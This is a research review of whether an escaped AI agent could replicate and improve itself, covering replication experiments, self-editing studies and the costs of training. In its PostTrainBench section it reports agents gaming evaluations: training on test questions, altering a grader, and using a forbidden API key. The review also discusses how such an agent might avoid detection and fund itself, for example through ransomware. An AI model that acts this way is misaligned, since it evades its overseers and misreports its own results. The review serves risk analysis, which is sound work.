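DreamFoundries' *gemma-4-26B-A4B-it MLX 8-bit*, a compressed copy of the model in Anthropic's test, takes up 25 GB, so it fits easily on one H100. GLM-5.2 has 744 billion parameters and takes up more than a terabyte. At 8 bits per weight it would need about 744 GB, more than a machine with eight H100s can hold. At 4 bits it would fit on one such machine, probably with some loss of quality, or on more than 90 TV boxes with 4 GB each (own arithmetic). An agent running on household devices therefore couldn't easily switch to the best open model, and would have to find better hardware or wait for a better small model.

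Zhou and Freeman expect models with 30 billion parameters or fewer to reach GLM-5.2's level by the end of 2026, if small models keep improving at their past rate. An agent could then become much more capable without using more memory.

Experts quoted in Live Science's *AI self-replication hacks 'no longer purely theoretical,' study finds* point out that moving hundreds of gigabytes around a company's network would probably look suspicious if anyone were monitoring it. This is a serious problem for an agent that copies a large model between office computers, but less so for one on a rented server, where an ordinary customer might also download an open-weight model. Zhou and Freeman note that a copy can also download its weights from a public site instead of receiving them from another copy.

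An agent that switched models would lose its earlier fine-tuning, since even a LoRA made for one model generally won't work on another. But if it had kept its training records, it could repeat the fine-tuning on the new model for little more than the original cost. It might not have the same goals after the switch.

### What the agent could pay for

Segerie's $1 an hour is probably low for an H100, but it makes the comparison easy. The costs below are this report's own calculations and cover only the final training run, not failed attempts, data or storage. The third row uses the training compute that Epoch AI lists for Kimi K2.5, an open-weight model that the Chinese company Moonshot released in January 2026.

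| Training run | FLOP | H100-hours | Cost at $1 an hour |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning a 9-billion-parameter model on 10 million tokens | 5.4 × 10¹⁷ | 0.4 | 40 cents |
| Reinforcement learning on 1,000 tasks | 4.3 × 10¹⁹ | 30 | $30 |
| A model like Kimi K2.5 | 5.8 × 10²⁴ | 4 million | $4 million |
| A model like Grok 4 | 5 × 10²⁶ | 350 million | $350 million |

Almost any agent with an income could afford the first two. Rohlf notes that a company may pay tens of thousands of dollars for a report of a single software flaw. That would cover hundreds of such runs, or several months' rent on a machine with eight H100s, which can run a compressed GLM-5.2.

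Kimi K2.5 came out only six months after Grok 4 and was trained with about a ninetieth of the computing power, but it scored about the same on the Capabilities Index. The hijacked fleet would therefore need much less time to match Grok 4 than the thousand years it would take to repeat Grok 4's training run. Even on the same generous assumptions, though, training a Kimi K2.5 would take the fleet about 12 years.

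A criminal agent could raise the $4 million more quickly, since Rohlf puts the average ransomware payment in 2024 at about $5 million. The agent would then need to rent around 1,700 H100s for 100 days without the providers discovering its identity, and get everything right the first time. If it succeeded, it would have a model about as good as one it could have downloaded for free. Training from scratch would make sense only if the agent needed a kind of model that nobody had released.

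To get ahead of the open-weight models, the agent would have to spend closer to the amount in the last row. Stealing that much isn't impossible. Rohlf cites estimates that North Korea stole between $600 million and $1 billion in cryptocurrency in 2022. But the agent would need about 145,000 H100s to finish training in 100 days, and it's hard to see how it could rent or steal that many in secret.

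An escaped agent could therefore afford to fine-tune a small model every day and to replace it whenever a better one came out that fit on its hardware, but it couldn't afford to train a frontier model. Its general ability would depend mostly on which models AI companies released. If they stopped publishing weights, the agent would have only the last good model it had downloaded and whatever improvements it could make by fine-tuning.

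## Replication experiments on unfamiliar machines

An escaped agent gains nothing from downloading a better model if it can't get the model running. The machines it reaches may lack the right software, have too little memory or use a kind of processor it has never used, and nobody will be there to help. Since 2024, several groups of researchers have put agents on test computers to see how well they handle such problems. Most experiments show only how an agent handles one new machine, or a few in a row. Anthropic's study of October 2026 also examined whether later copies did better than earlier ones.

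### The first tests

In December 2024, researchers at Fudan University in Shanghai reported testing two open-weight models, Meta's Llama 3.1 70B and Alibaba's Qwen2.5 72B. They gave each model a scaffold with access to the operating system and told it to copy itself. According to Live Science's *AI can now replicate itself*, Llama produced a working copy in 50% of its trials and Qwen in 90%, with 10 trials in the test. The agents had to find out which files they consisted of and make a plan themselves. When they ran into missing files or conflicting programs, they often closed the other program, restarted the computer or searched it for clues. These are tactical adaptations, like typing "python3" when "python" fails.

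In a 2025 follow-up, a smaller model, Qwen2.5-32B, had a 70% success rate. *Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate* points out that the agent had direct access to the target computer, so it didn't have to break in.

*RepliBench*, by Black, Cooper Stickland and colleagues, tests the parts of replication separately: obtaining computing power, obtaining model weights, setting up copies and keeping them running. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) ran the tests on seven leading models. The models were good at obtaining computing power but struggled to set up copies and keep access to the machines. Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet had a better than even chance of succeeding at least once in ten tries on 15 of the 20 groups of tasks. AISI warned that a model could pass every test and still fail to combine the parts.

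If replication takes eight steps and an agent succeeds at each one 90% of the time, it completes all eight in 43% of attempts (0.9⁸). If it notices every failure and gets one more try with the same odds, its success rate per step rises to 99% and its overall rate to 92%. A modest ability to recover from mistakes can therefore make an agent much better at replicating, even if it is no more likely to succeed at each step on its first try.

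### Palisade's vulnerable servers

Palisade Research, an AI safety group in Berkeley, tested hacking and self-replication together in May 2026. For *Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate*, its researchers told an agent on one simulated computer to break into another and install a working model there. They made this fairly easy by giving the agent the target's address, planting a single simple flaw in a website on the target, and leaving login details where a successful intruder would find them. The target had no defences and had processors powerful enough to run the model. The agent had to work out what the flaw was, how to use it, and how to copy and start the model, without human help during a run.

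The open-weight models tried to copy their own weights. Qwen3.6-27B succeeded in 16 of 48 runs (33%), and the much larger Qwen3.5-122B-A10B in 9 of 47 (19%). Anthropic's and OpenAI's models have no access to their own weights, so they tried to install Qwen3.5-122B-A10B instead. Claude Opus 4, released in May 2025, succeeded in 6% of runs, while Claude Opus 4.6, released nine months later, succeeded in 81%. OpenAI's GPT-5 failed in all 47 runs, and GPT-5.4 succeeded in 12 of 36.

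These rates exclude runs in which the model refused the task. GPT-5.4 refused in 46 of 82 runs, so its success rate over all runs was 15%. For Opus 4.6 it was 72%.

Casanova-Mazet, an expert quoted in Live Science, called the rise from 6% to 81% the new part of the study. Anthropic produced this growth in capability by training and releasing new models. None of the agents in the test had improved itself. An escaped agent could have made the same gain only by getting access to the newer model.

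Palisade's counts for the three Anthropic models show where the improvement came from:

| Model | Runs without a refusal | Took control of the target | Copied the weights | Started the model | Got an answer from it |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4 | 36 | 36 | 8 | 4 | 2 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 37 | 37 | 32 | 26 | 6 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 36 | 35 | 35 | 34 | 29 |

Opus 4 already broke in every time, so later models had no room to improve at breaking in. They got better at the ordinary work that follows, such as moving about 119 GB of weights, installing the right software and getting the model to respond. An escaped agent would have to do this kind of work on every new machine, however it got in.

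The agents also adapted their tactics in ways nobody had suggested to them. In some runs, most often with Opus 4.6, the agent downloaded Qwen's public weights from Hugging Face, a site that hosts open-weight models, instead of copying them across the network.

Palisade also tested whether copies could make further copies. In one run, it gave a single prompt to Qwen3.6-27B on a server in Canada. The model copied itself to a server in the United States, that copy spread to one in Finland, and the next to one in India, all in 2 hours and 41 minutes and without human help. Each target had a different flaw. At the 33% success rate from the earlier test, three successes in a row would happen only about once in 27 attempts, so the run shows that a chain is possible but not that it's likely.

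An agent wouldn't need a high success rate to spread, though. Each replication took 30 to 60 minutes, so an agent that found one suitable target an hour would average more than one new copy a day even at a 6% success rate. Palisade thinks finding such targets would probably be the main bottleneck, because few servers on the internet have both suitable processors and flaws that these models can exploit.

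In a longer series of runs with Qwen3.5-122B-A10B, the success rate was 19% for the original agent, 9% for its copies and 6% for the copies' copies. The targets differed at each stage, so the decline doesn't show that the agents were getting worse. But there was no sign that they were learning either, and they had little to learn from, because each copy started with the same instructions as the original and no account of what had worked for its parent. Copies did inherit the start-up scripts and folders their parents had set up, which varied from run to run. Selection could in principle act on these differences, but three generations are far too few to show whether it would.

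Palisade's researchers didn't fine-tune any model for the task or adjust the scaffold to suit a particular model. They think either step could raise the success rates. An escaped agent with records of successful attempts could try both, so it might become better at this task than it was when it escaped.

### A worm whose copies try again

In June 2026, researchers from the University of Toronto, the Vector Institute, the University of Cambridge and ServiceNow described a prototype worm that runs an AI model on the graphics processors of the computers it takes over and can use that model to work out how to infect more machines. According to Import AI, the worm combines open-weight models with "a well-designed harness", so people did some of the most important work before it started.

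When one copy of a self-replicating AI agent fails to break into a machine, another can try again with fresh reasoning. This gives the agent an advantage over a conventional worm, which usually carries a fixed set of attacks and fails the same way each time it meets a machine that resists them.

When a second copy succeeds after the first fails, it may have learned from the first copy's mistake or just happened to try something better. An experiment could test this by giving only some copies a record of the failed attempt. If both groups did equally well on the second try, the worm would be benefiting from variety rather than learning. Import AI describes the copies as starting afresh, which fits variety better than learning.

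### Anthropic's nine kinds of hardware

Zhou and Freeman ran several experiments at Anthropic, using different models for different parts of the problem. They didn't demonstrate a small model spreading by itself through people's homes, though their results are easy to misread that way when combined.

In one experiment, Qwen3.5-9B had to get a model running on nine types of machine and succeeded on eight. According to Tom's Hardware, these included Apple computers, a PC with a gaming graphics card, ordinary servers, Nvidia's small Jetson Nano boards, and specialised AI chips from Google and AMD. These machines need different software to run a model. Someone writing a conventional worm would have to prepare for each type in advance, whereas the agent could work out what to do once it reached the machine.

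This is strong evidence of tactical adaptation by a small model, with two qualifications. Its training data probably covered much of this hardware, since there is plenty of advice online about running AI models on Macs and Nvidia cards, and it might do worse on a device released after its training ended. Succeeding on eight types of machine also doesn't establish a high success rate, because an agent could succeed once on each type and still fail in most attempts.

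Working out how to use a machine after reaching it is also slow. Anthropic estimates that, at the speed of the cheap TV boxes in the study, Qwen3.5-9B would need 28 to 51 hours to set up a model, and the larger Gemma4-26B-A4B would need 71 to 150 hours. Tom's Hardware notes that conventional malware can run within seconds if its author has guessed correctly about the target. It suggests that a hybrid could use ordinary code for routine work and an AI model only when something unexpected came up. An agent could build such a hybrid itself by saving each solution as a script, so that later copies would need to reason only about unfamiliar devices.

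To test the whole sequence, Zhou and Freeman set up eight cloud computers that imitated Android devices. They deliberately left a control connection open on each one, so the agent didn't have to get past a password. The agent had to move from one device to the next, transfer files and start a model on each. Using GLM-5.2, the agent reached all eight devices in four of five trials and seven devices in the other trial.

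GLM-5.2 was far too big for the devices, so it ran on a separate server throughout and installed a much smaller model, Llama 3.1 8B, on each device instead of copying itself. Shutting down that server would have stopped the spread unless the small models could carry on alone. That is doubtful, because no other open-weight model in the test completed the sequence without GLM-5.2 directing it. The smaller models could ask a larger one for help, but didn't manage to do so usefully.

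The Straits Times' *AI models may soon self-replicate without access to data centres* likewise reports that models with fewer than 30 billion parameters could do many of the steps but struggled to complete all of them in order, the problem AISI had warned about in 2025. Yet Qwen3.6-27B, also below that size, completed the sequence in Palisade's test and copied its own weights. Palisade's targets were powerful servers, and each agent had to infect only one. The model size needed therefore depends a good deal on the machines and the task.

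Zhou and Freeman forecast that small models will match GLM-5.2 by the end of 2026. They base this on the past trend in Epoch AI's Capabilities Index, which measures general ability rather than replication. Palisade's results offer a rough check on whether small models are also getting better at replication. Qwen3.5-35B-A3B failed in all 25 of its runs, while its successor, Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, succeeded in 4 of 31 with the same number of parameters. Small models seem to be improving, although two models are too few to establish a trend. The improvement came from the developer, as it did with Anthropic's larger models.

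### Notes from earlier generations

Anthropic also tested copies that inherit notes from their predecessors. With these notes, the success rate of Qwen3.5-9B agents rose from 45% to 84% by the fifth generation, according to Digital Trends. Parents could also pass on prompts and code.

Digital Trends compares this to the theory of Lamarck, the French naturalist who thought that animals pass on traits they acquire during their lives. This kind of inheritance can work much faster than selection. An agent that solves a problem can tell its descendants the solution straight away, whereas selection would spread the solution only as copies without it died out.

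With notes, the failure rate fell from 55% to 16%, a large gain. But a population could do almost as well without them. If three copies each had an independent 45% chance of success, at least one would succeed 83% of the time. Notes would then mainly save effort, which matters a lot on hardware so slow that a single attempt takes more than a day. If the early failures had a common cause, such as a missing piece of knowledge, extra attempts would help less and notes would be more valuable.

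How far the gain would carry over to other machines depends on what the notes contained. Advice to check the free memory before choosing a model could help almost anywhere, including on devices that no earlier copy had encountered, while the name of the right software for one type of TV box is useless on a Mac. Digital Trends doesn't report whether the fifth generation worked on new hardware or mention a control group.

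Agents sometimes do better simply because a longer prompt makes them more careful, so a good control would give some agents equally long notes about an unrelated job. To test whether the lessons were general, researchers could put the fifth generation on a type of machine that none of its ancestors had encountered and compare it with agents that had no notes. If its advantage disappeared, the lineage would have learned about particular devices rather than about setting up models.

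The result also can't show how long the improvement would continue. An agent that starts at 45% can gain at most 55 percentage points, by the same reasoning that Bobadilla-Suarez and colleagues apply to agents with fixed weights. The agents gained 39 of those points in five generations. A harder task, on which the first generation nearly always failed, would leave more room to see whether the gains continued or soon levelled off.

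Even a long series of gains on such a task would be tactical adaptation unless the agents also got better at unrelated work. Notes and code don't change the model's weights, so if defenders deleted the notes, the next generation would presumably start again at about 45%. The agents in the other studies didn't make themselves more capable either. They succeeded more often when a developer had released a better model or when more copies tried.

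### How realistic the tests were

Jamieson O'Reilly, a specialist in offensive cybersecurity, thinks Palisade's results would look much less frightening in a real company. In Futurism's *Researchers Alarmed by AI That Can Self-Replicate Into Another Machine*, he compares many of the test environments to "soft jelly" and notes that the researchers planted the weaknesses. He believes this is probably the first time an AI model has exploited a flaw to copy itself onto a new server, but adds that malware has been spreading copies of itself for decades. Bonifacic (2026), in *What Happens When AI Starts Self-Replicating?*, also finds the threat in Anthropic's warning less novel than it seems.

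Palisade concedes much of this in its paper. Its targets had none of the usual protections, and real websites rarely leave login details where its agents found them. It replies that its main contribution is the copying that follows a break-in, and that other work shows models getting better at breaking in. This is a reasonable answer about the direction of progress, but AISI's warning still applies. An agent that can break into a hard target in one test and copy itself from an easy target in another might fail to do both on the same machine.

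O'Reilly also argues that sending 100 GB through a company's network every time the agent took over a machine would almost certainly expose the agent. Palisade answers that companies working with AI routinely move files this large, and that its agents used several methods to transfer them. It adds that a replication takes at most an hour, while the median company takes 10 days to notice an intruder. O'Reilly seems right about companies with good monitoring. His objection is weaker for small models, since a 9-billion-parameter model takes up only about 18 GB, and weaker still for home networks, which usually nobody monitors.

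Tom's Hardware's main criticism of Anthropic's study is that the models able to replicate reliably don't fit on the devices. Zhou and Freeman accept that this is true today but forecast that the gap will close. Tom's Hardware also calculates that infecting a fleet as large as Kimwolf would take about 6,300 years of agents' work, even at the fastest setup speed. However, the copies would be working at the same time. If every copy made another one every 28 hours and none were lost, a single copy could become two million in less than a month (own arithmetic). Real spread would be slower because agents would fail, run out of suitable devices and lose machines to defenders.

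The lack of active defenders in these experiments matters even more for adaptation than for replication. Palisade's targets had no defences, and Anthropic didn't test real-world security controls. The machines differed, but they didn't change while the agent tried different approaches. A defender who noticed the first attempt could block the second, and a note about what worked might be out of date by the time a later copy read it.

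## Experiments in which agents change their own tools or weights

The copies in Anthropic's replication test did better because they inherited notes, so deleting the notes would undo the gain. Other researchers have let agents change more of themselves, including the code that runs them and the model's weights. None of these agents had escaped. People set up the computers they ran on and the tests they used to check whether a change had helped. Some of their methods would work about as well on a stolen server, but others depend on help that an escaped agent would find hard to replace.

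### Agents that rewrite their scaffold

In 2003 the computer scientist Jürgen Schmidhuber described the Gödel machine, a program that would rewrite its own code whenever it could prove mathematically that the new version would do better. Such proofs are practically impossible for ordinary software, so *Darwin Gödel Machine* (Zhang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) instead lets coding agents change their own code and tests the results on programming problems. All the agents run on the same model, whose weights stay fixed.

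The system keeps an archive of agents, which starts with a single simple one. Each round has four steps:

1. The system picks a parent from the archive.
2. The parent edits a copy of its own code. It might, for example, write a better tool for changing part of a file.
3. The new agent attempts a set of programming problems, and a program checks its solutions.
4. The new agent joins the archive if it can still edit code. Otherwise the system discards it.

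The archive also keeps agents that aren't among the best. A change that does little at first may become useful when a later agent builds on it, and the system can return to an old branch if newer ones stop improving.

After 80 rounds, the best agent solved 50% of its test problems from SWE-bench, a collection of bugs in real open-source software, up from 20% for the first agent. On Polyglot, a set of exercises in several programming languages, the score rose from 14.2% to 30.7%. All of these gains came from changes to ordinary code, so even an escaped agent that rented its model could pass them on to its copies.

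People had chosen the problems, though, and had written the part of the system that picks parents and maintains the archive. The agents couldn't change that part. A 2026 successor, Hyperagents, removes some of this restriction. *Hyper Algorithm Design Agent* (2026) reports that Hyperagents also makes the procedure for modifying agents editable, which has brought gains in several domains. The agent and its method of improvement can then develop together, but the weights still don't change.

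Hebbar, Manawat and colleagues (2026), in *SIA*, observe that scaffold edits mostly fix ordinary software problems, such as a program that misreads the model's answers or gives up after one error. The edits rarely produce specialised reasoning that the model couldn't have managed with any prompt. A large gain may therefore mean that the first scaffold left much of the model's ability unused, and an agent that escaped with a good scaffold would have less to gain from such edits.

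### A model that writes its own training data

Zweiger, Pari and colleagues (2025), in *Self-Adapting Language Models*, had a model write the text for its own fine-tuning. In one use of their method, called SEAL, the model has to learn the contents of a passage:

1. The model reads the passage and writes new text based on it, such as a list of things that follow from it.
2. A program trains a LoRA on this text.
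3. The retrained model answers questions about the passage without seeing it.
4. The program compares the scores from several attempts and trains the model to write more of the kind of text that led to high scores.

When the program fine-tuned the model on the passage alone, it answered 33.5% of the questions correctly. After two rounds of reinforcement learning, it answered 47% correctly when fine-tuned on text it had written itself.

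The first three steps teach the model some facts, while the fourth makes it better at writing study material, which could help with any passage. *Recursive Self-Editing* (Zhang and Li, 2026) points out that SEAL discards the adapted weights after each episode. The model therefore keeps its improved skill at writing study material but not the facts from each passage.

The fourth step takes a lot of compute because the program has to complete a fine-tuning run to score each piece of text. It also needs questions with known answers. Zweiger and colleagues suggest that the model could write the questions itself. An escaped agent might do this with the manual for unfamiliar software. But it could also save the manual and look things up when needed, which would take less compute and couldn't damage its weights.

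Another group, Cheong, Cong and colleagues (2026), ran SEAL as a baseline in *Search over Self-Edit Strategies for LLM Adaptation*, using two different instructions. Over four rounds, the model's texts became 43% longer when it had to list implications of 50 training passages and 25% shorter when it had to rewrite the passages (own arithmetic). Training changed how the model wrote, but length doesn't measure how much it learned from the text.

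### Choosing between scaffold edits and retraining

In May 2026, Hebbar and colleagues, most of whom work at the company Hexo Labs, released SIA, a system that can change both an agent's scaffold and its weights. SIA uses Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.6 to improve an agent that runs on gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight model from OpenAI. Sonnet writes the first scaffold from a description of the task. The agent then attempts the task, and Sonnet reads the complete log, including commands and errors. Sonnet chooses whether to rewrite the scaffold or train a LoRA, and the cycle repeats.

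In all three reported tasks, Sonnet began by changing the scaffold and switched to training when the scores stopped rising. It also chose which reinforcement learning method to use. In one task, the agent had to write a fast program for an H100, and most attempts failed to run or were very slow. Sonnet chose a method that learns mainly from the few good attempts.

| Task and score | First scaffold | After scaffold edits | After training as well | Best earlier result |
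|---|---|---|---|---|
| Naming the charge in Chinese criminal cases (% correct) | 13.5 | 50.0 | 70.1 | 45.0 |
| Writing a fast H100 program (speed score) | 0.105 | 0.120 | 1.475 | 1.292 |
| Cleaning up gene-activity data (score out of 1) | 0.048 | 0.241 | 0.289 | 0.240 |

Training made the biggest difference to the H100 program. Scaffold edits had made it only 1.14 times faster than the first version, and training made it 14 times faster.

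The legal result is harder to interpret because the 70.1% may include some tuning to the cases used to measure it. The scaffold edits led to a conventional text classifier, a small statistical program that learns from labelled cases. Training then taught the model to write better classification scripts, and each script was scored on the same 913 cases that Hebbar and colleagues used for the final result.

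In the gene-activity task, the improvement came from two lines of code that round the results to whole numbers and remove any negative ones. Anyone can now put those lines in a script, and a copy with the original weights could use them. This counts against Hebbar and colleagues' argument that training gives a model knowledge that no scaffold edit can supply. The fast H100 program is also a file that such a copy could use. Training may still have been the best way to find both solutions. An escaped agent could retrain one copy to search for solutions and give the other copies only what it found.

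Hebbar and colleagues also scored each model SIA trained only on the task it had trained for, so their results don't show whether it got better at anything else. SIA used a separate model, Sonnet, to choose the edits. Anthropic could cut off an escaped agent that depended on Sonnet, just as other providers could cut off agents that rent their models. The agent could try an open-weight model instead, but that model might choose worse edits.

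### Editing the weights without training

In November 2026, two groups reported that a model could improve itself by writing a program that changes its weights directly. The model chose the changes by reasoning about its own behaviour, much as a programmer looks for a bug, whereas ordinary training calculates them.

A language model processes text in layers, and each layer passes on long lists of numbers called hidden states. The model can compare the average hidden state when its answers are wrong with the average when they are right. The difference gives a direction, u, that might have something to do with the mistakes. If W is a table of weights that helps produce the layer's output, this edit changes how strongly the output points in that direction:

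W_new = W − α u uᵀ W

The vector u has length 1, so u uᵀ W is exactly the part of W that writes along u. Setting α to 1 removes that part, setting it to 0.5 halves it, and setting it to a negative number strengthens it. The part of W that writes at right angles to u stays the same.

Zhang and Li had Qwen3.8-27B, an open-weight model with 27 billion parameters, edit its own weights. In each round, the model answered 500 new mathematics problems four times each, studied its right and wrong answers, and inspected its weights. Eight separate sessions each produced one edit. A program then tested the edits on 500 other problems that the model couldn't see, and merged the best edit into the weights if it beat the current model. The edited model started the next round.

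Over five rounds, accuracy on these hidden problems rose from 73.95% to 76.45%. The first four rounds added 1.2, 0.5, 0.1 and 0.7 percentage points, and the fifth produced no edit worth keeping. The 0.1-point gain is two more correct answers out of 2,000. When a program picks the best of eight edits by such small margins, the measured gain will usually overstate the real improvement.

A fairer test used another 500 problems that were not used to choose edits. Accuracy on these rose from 76.3% to 77.75%, or 29 more correct answers out of 2,000 (own arithmetic). Zhang and Li give no margin of error for this gain, and they tested only mathematics.

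The method is called gradient-free because it skips calculating gradients, the step that makes training need so much memory. An agent could therefore use the method on any machine that can run its model. But the testing takes a lot of computation. Each round required about 20,000 answers to mathematics problems, some of them thousands of words long, and the study used eight GPUs (graphics processors like the H100).

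### An agent that shortened its own replies

*Self-Upgrading Embodied Agents* (Fan, He and colleagues, 2026) applied the same idea to an agent that does household tasks in a text-based game. In one task, the agent has 50 steps to find an alarm clock and look at it under a desk lamp. Each reply should end in an action, such as opening a drawer.

The agent ran on Qwen3.5-27B and had four sessions to improve itself. Before the second session, it played 128 practice games and wasted 1,366 of its 4,418 steps. It worked out from the records that every wasted reply had reached the 512-token limit before naming an action. It compared its hidden states during short replies and cut-off ones, then tried weakening the difference between them in the last layer. This had no effect, and neither did a later edit to layer 48. It then edited layer 16, which seemed to make the replies longer, so it reversed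 the edit's direction and made it stronger.

The final edit changed one of the model's 1,184 blocks of weights and made that block's output along one direction 11 times stronger. On household tasks that the agent hadn't practised, completion rose from 41.6% to 45.2%, and the share of wasted steps fell from 45.9% to 39.5%. Completion also rose in rooms the agent had never seen, from 37.8% to 42.2%. The improvement carried over to new tasks, but all of them were in the same game.

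The agent kept no edits in the other three sessions. In the fourth session, its own small tests seemed to show that an edit had improved results, but 256 games that it had not been able to practise showed no improvement, and the agent withdrew the edit.

The agent did much of this work itself, including choosing which layer to edit and in which direction. But the researchers had set the 512-token limit that caused the wasted steps, and their scaffold worsened the problem by putting the end of each cut-off reply into the next prompt as if it were an action. An escaped agent could probably solve much of the problem by raising the limit or rewriting the prompt. Fan and colleagues rule out such fixes because longer replies and prompts require more computation at every step, but they don't test how well a simple fix would have worked.

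They also describe the process as free of human intervention, which slightly overstates it. In the first session, the agent usually compared versions on only 16 games, too few to detect a small improvement. The researchers then changed the rules to require at least 64 games in short comparisons, and the one successful session came after this change.

### Larger gains and a broken model

The same group found a larger improvement in mathematics. In *Language Models Can Rewrite Their Own Weights* (Fan, He and colleagues, 2026), the best edit raised Qwen3.5-27B's accuracy from 57.2% to 63.8% on 490 new problems. Before the edits, the model often failed to finish its answers, and in one case it repeated the same sentence 549 times until it ran out of tokens. The successful edits made unfinished answers less common.

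This edit came from one of eight sessions. The model withdrew its edit in five of them. It submitted an edit in the other three, and two of those gave a statistically clear improvement. Each session began with the original weights, so no session built on another's improvements. Zhang and Li's much smaller gains are better evidence about what happens when an edited model makes the next edit.

The group also overwrote eight rows of weights with noise in a copy of the model and asked the intact model to repair it. The damaged copy solved none of the mathematics problems before the repair and 33% afterward. It also regained 83% of its original accuracy on image tasks, although the intact model had used only text problems to find the repair. This is the broadest transfer in any of these studies, but it restored an ability that the model already had. An escaped agent with a damaged weights file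 could more easily download a clean copy than repair the file.

Smaller models did badly. The 2-billion-parameter version of Qwen3.5 made no edit, and the 4-billion version made edits that stopped it from solving anything, then withdrew them. The 9-billion version submitted an edit that cut its accuracy from 47.5% to zero. In the household study, too, only the 27-billion model kept an edit. The small models that fit easily on household devices therefore seem unable to use this method for now.

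None of the published work described here independently confirms these gains. Zhang and Li give the general idea some independent support, since they also found that a 27-billion-parameter Qwen model could improve its mathematics this way. But they used a newer model and different problems, and got a smaller gain. The repair of the damaged copy and the household result come only from Fan and colleagues, and SIA's scores likewise come from its developers.

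### Agents that train other models

The weight edits above make small changes to a model that already works well. In *PostTrainBench*, Rank, Bhatnagar and colleagues (2026) gave agents the bigger job of training a base model to do well on a benchmark. A base model can predict text but hasn't learned to follow instructions properly.

In *PostTrainBench*, each agent gets one H100 GPU for 10 hours, internet access and one of four base models with up to 4 billion parameters. It trains the model for one of seven benchmarks, which cover mathematics, science, programming, software tools, creative writing and health advice. According to Epoch AI's page on PostTrainBench, the rules allow no starter code and no human help during the run. The agent has to find its own data, choose a training method and decide when to stop.

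In one run, Claude Opus 4.5 trained Google's Gemma-3-4B to write short programs. Its first attempt used more than 200,000 examples and ran out of time. Claude then cut the number to 20,000, added a missing file that the trained model needed to load, and trained again with 30,000. Gemma's score rose from 0% to 37.3% in a little over nine hours. Running Claude cost $4.62, and renting the H100 GPU would cost up to about $30 more.

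The overall results in March 2026 were much weaker than in this example. The best agent, Claude Opus 4.6, averaged 23.2%, compared with 7.5% for the base models without further training and 51.1% for the official versions trained by their developers. The base models reached 18.1% when the researchers put a few worked examples in the prompt, so most of the agents' gain came from teaching models to present their answers properly. Rank and colleagues expect agents to reach about 30% mainly in this way.

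More recent agents have done much better. *TrainExplorer* (2026), a November preprint, reports scores for Qwen3-4B, one of the four base models. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol raised the model's average from 4.5% to 36.5%, compared with 44.8% for the official version. Claude Opus 4.8 reached 30.8%, and the open-weight Kimi K3 reached 30.3%. GPT-5.6 Sol closed 79% of the gap between the base model and the official version, while Opus 4.6 had closed 36% in March (own arithmetic). The improvement is probably real, although the comparison is rough because the March figure covers all four base models.

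Agents sometimes beat a model's developers on a single benchmark. GPT-5.6 Sol's version of Qwen3-4B scored 93.5% at using software tools, while the official version scored 84%. In competition mathematics, the agent's version scored only 15%, compared with 26.7% for the official one. The official model also has to do many other things, while the agent can spend all its effort on one benchmark.

Other groups are making agents better at this work. *Training LLM Agents to Automate LLM Post-Training with RSI-Dojo* (2026) reports that several have improved results by giving agents a more organised way to find data, record experiments and plan training. RSI-Dojo supplies many practice tasks that developers can use to train the skill into a model. If developers release such models openly, an escaped agent could download one and become better at training without teaching itself.

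An escaped agent would usually start with an official open-weight model rather than a base model, so it would have to improve on the official version. These agents have done that only for narrow abilities, but this could still be useful to an agent that mostly needs to do one job, such as setting itself up on unfamiliar machines.

### What the agents did to raise their scores

Agents in Rank and colleagues' study sometimes cheated. The researchers used an AI model to check for forbidden data and models, and it flagged 23 violations by five agents in the later runs. Opus 4.6 accounted for 12 of them in 84 runs. In one case it copied programming problems from the benchmark into its training data and changed the function names to make the copying harder to notice. MiniMax M2.5 used all 448 questions in the science benchmark as training data, repeated ten times, and a comment in its code gave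 overfitting as the goal.

In an earlier version of the experiment, an OpenAI agent altered the test program to inflate its score. GPT-5.1 Codex Max acknowledged that the rules forbade using an OpenAI key to generate training data, then used one for that purpose about four and a half hours later. By then, the restriction was probably no longer in the text the model could see.

Kimi K2.5 failed several times to train one of the base models, then submitted the official version instead. This broke the rules, but for an escaped agent it would be the sensible choice. Training on the test questions would make much less sense, because it would produce a high score without improving the model, and the agent might then delete a more useful version.

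Agents could still train on test questions by accident. In one benchmark, the public data labelled "train" contains the test questions, and GPT-5.1 Codex Max repeatedly failed to notice. An escaped agent with no independent judge might never find out why its new model did well in testing but badly afterwards.

### Why the gains level off

Neither of the multi-round weight-editing experiments shows gains growing in later rounds, as they should if a better model were better at improving itself. Zhang and Li got their largest gain in the first round, and the household agent found no further improvement after its one successful edit, despite 14 comparisons in the next session. Longer runs don't always help either. In PostTrainBench, Opus 4.5 stopped improving after about five hours, and when Rank and colleagues allowed 20 hours, agents often stopped before using ten.

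A weak grader is one likely cause. Even with a reliable grader, a test can be too small to distinguish a real improvement from luck. In an earlier test of the household edit, Fan and colleagues ran each task eight times and found that nearly all the variation between tasks was random, so they ran each one 48 times for their final result. As a model improves and the remaining gains shrink, it needs more tests to detect them.

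A test can also reward the wrong thing. Hebbar and colleagues warn that SIA's scaffold and weights both adapt to the same fixed test and to each other, so the pair may do well on that test but badly when either part changes. Keeping some tasks hidden helps, as the household agent's fourth session showed, but an escaped agent would have to avoid looking at its own hidden tasks. It could do this by having one copy choose them and another do the training.

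#### Forgetting

Fine-tuning can damage a model's earlier abilities, a problem researchers call catastrophic forgetting. Zweiger and colleagues tested for it by applying one SEAL update after another to the same model. As the updates accumulated, the model got worse at answering questions about the passages used in earlier updates. SEAL had no special protection against this.

An escaped agent could reduce the problem by mixing old examples into each new training run. It could also train a separate LoRA for each job and load whichever one it needed, leaving the original weights intact. These files would be small enough to copy easily. But the agent would still have to pick the right LoRA, and having many of them wouldn't necessarily make it better at new kinds of work. Retraining might also change the agent's goals, which none of these scores measure.

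#### Training on its own output

A model that repeatedly trains on its own text may lose variety and eventually repeat its own mistakes. Researchers call the severe form model collapse. Zhang and Li cite this kind of drift as a reason to use outside problems to decide which edits to keep.

A simplified example shows how variety disappears. Let D be the chance that two randomly chosen answers use different methods. Suppose that each new model learns from n answers by the previous one and reproduces their mix of methods exactly. Some rare methods will be missing from the sample by chance, so on average

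D_new = (1 − 1/n) × D_old

D halves in about 69 rounds with 100 answers per round and in about 690 rounds with 1,000, so chance alone poses little danger to an agent that keeps many records.

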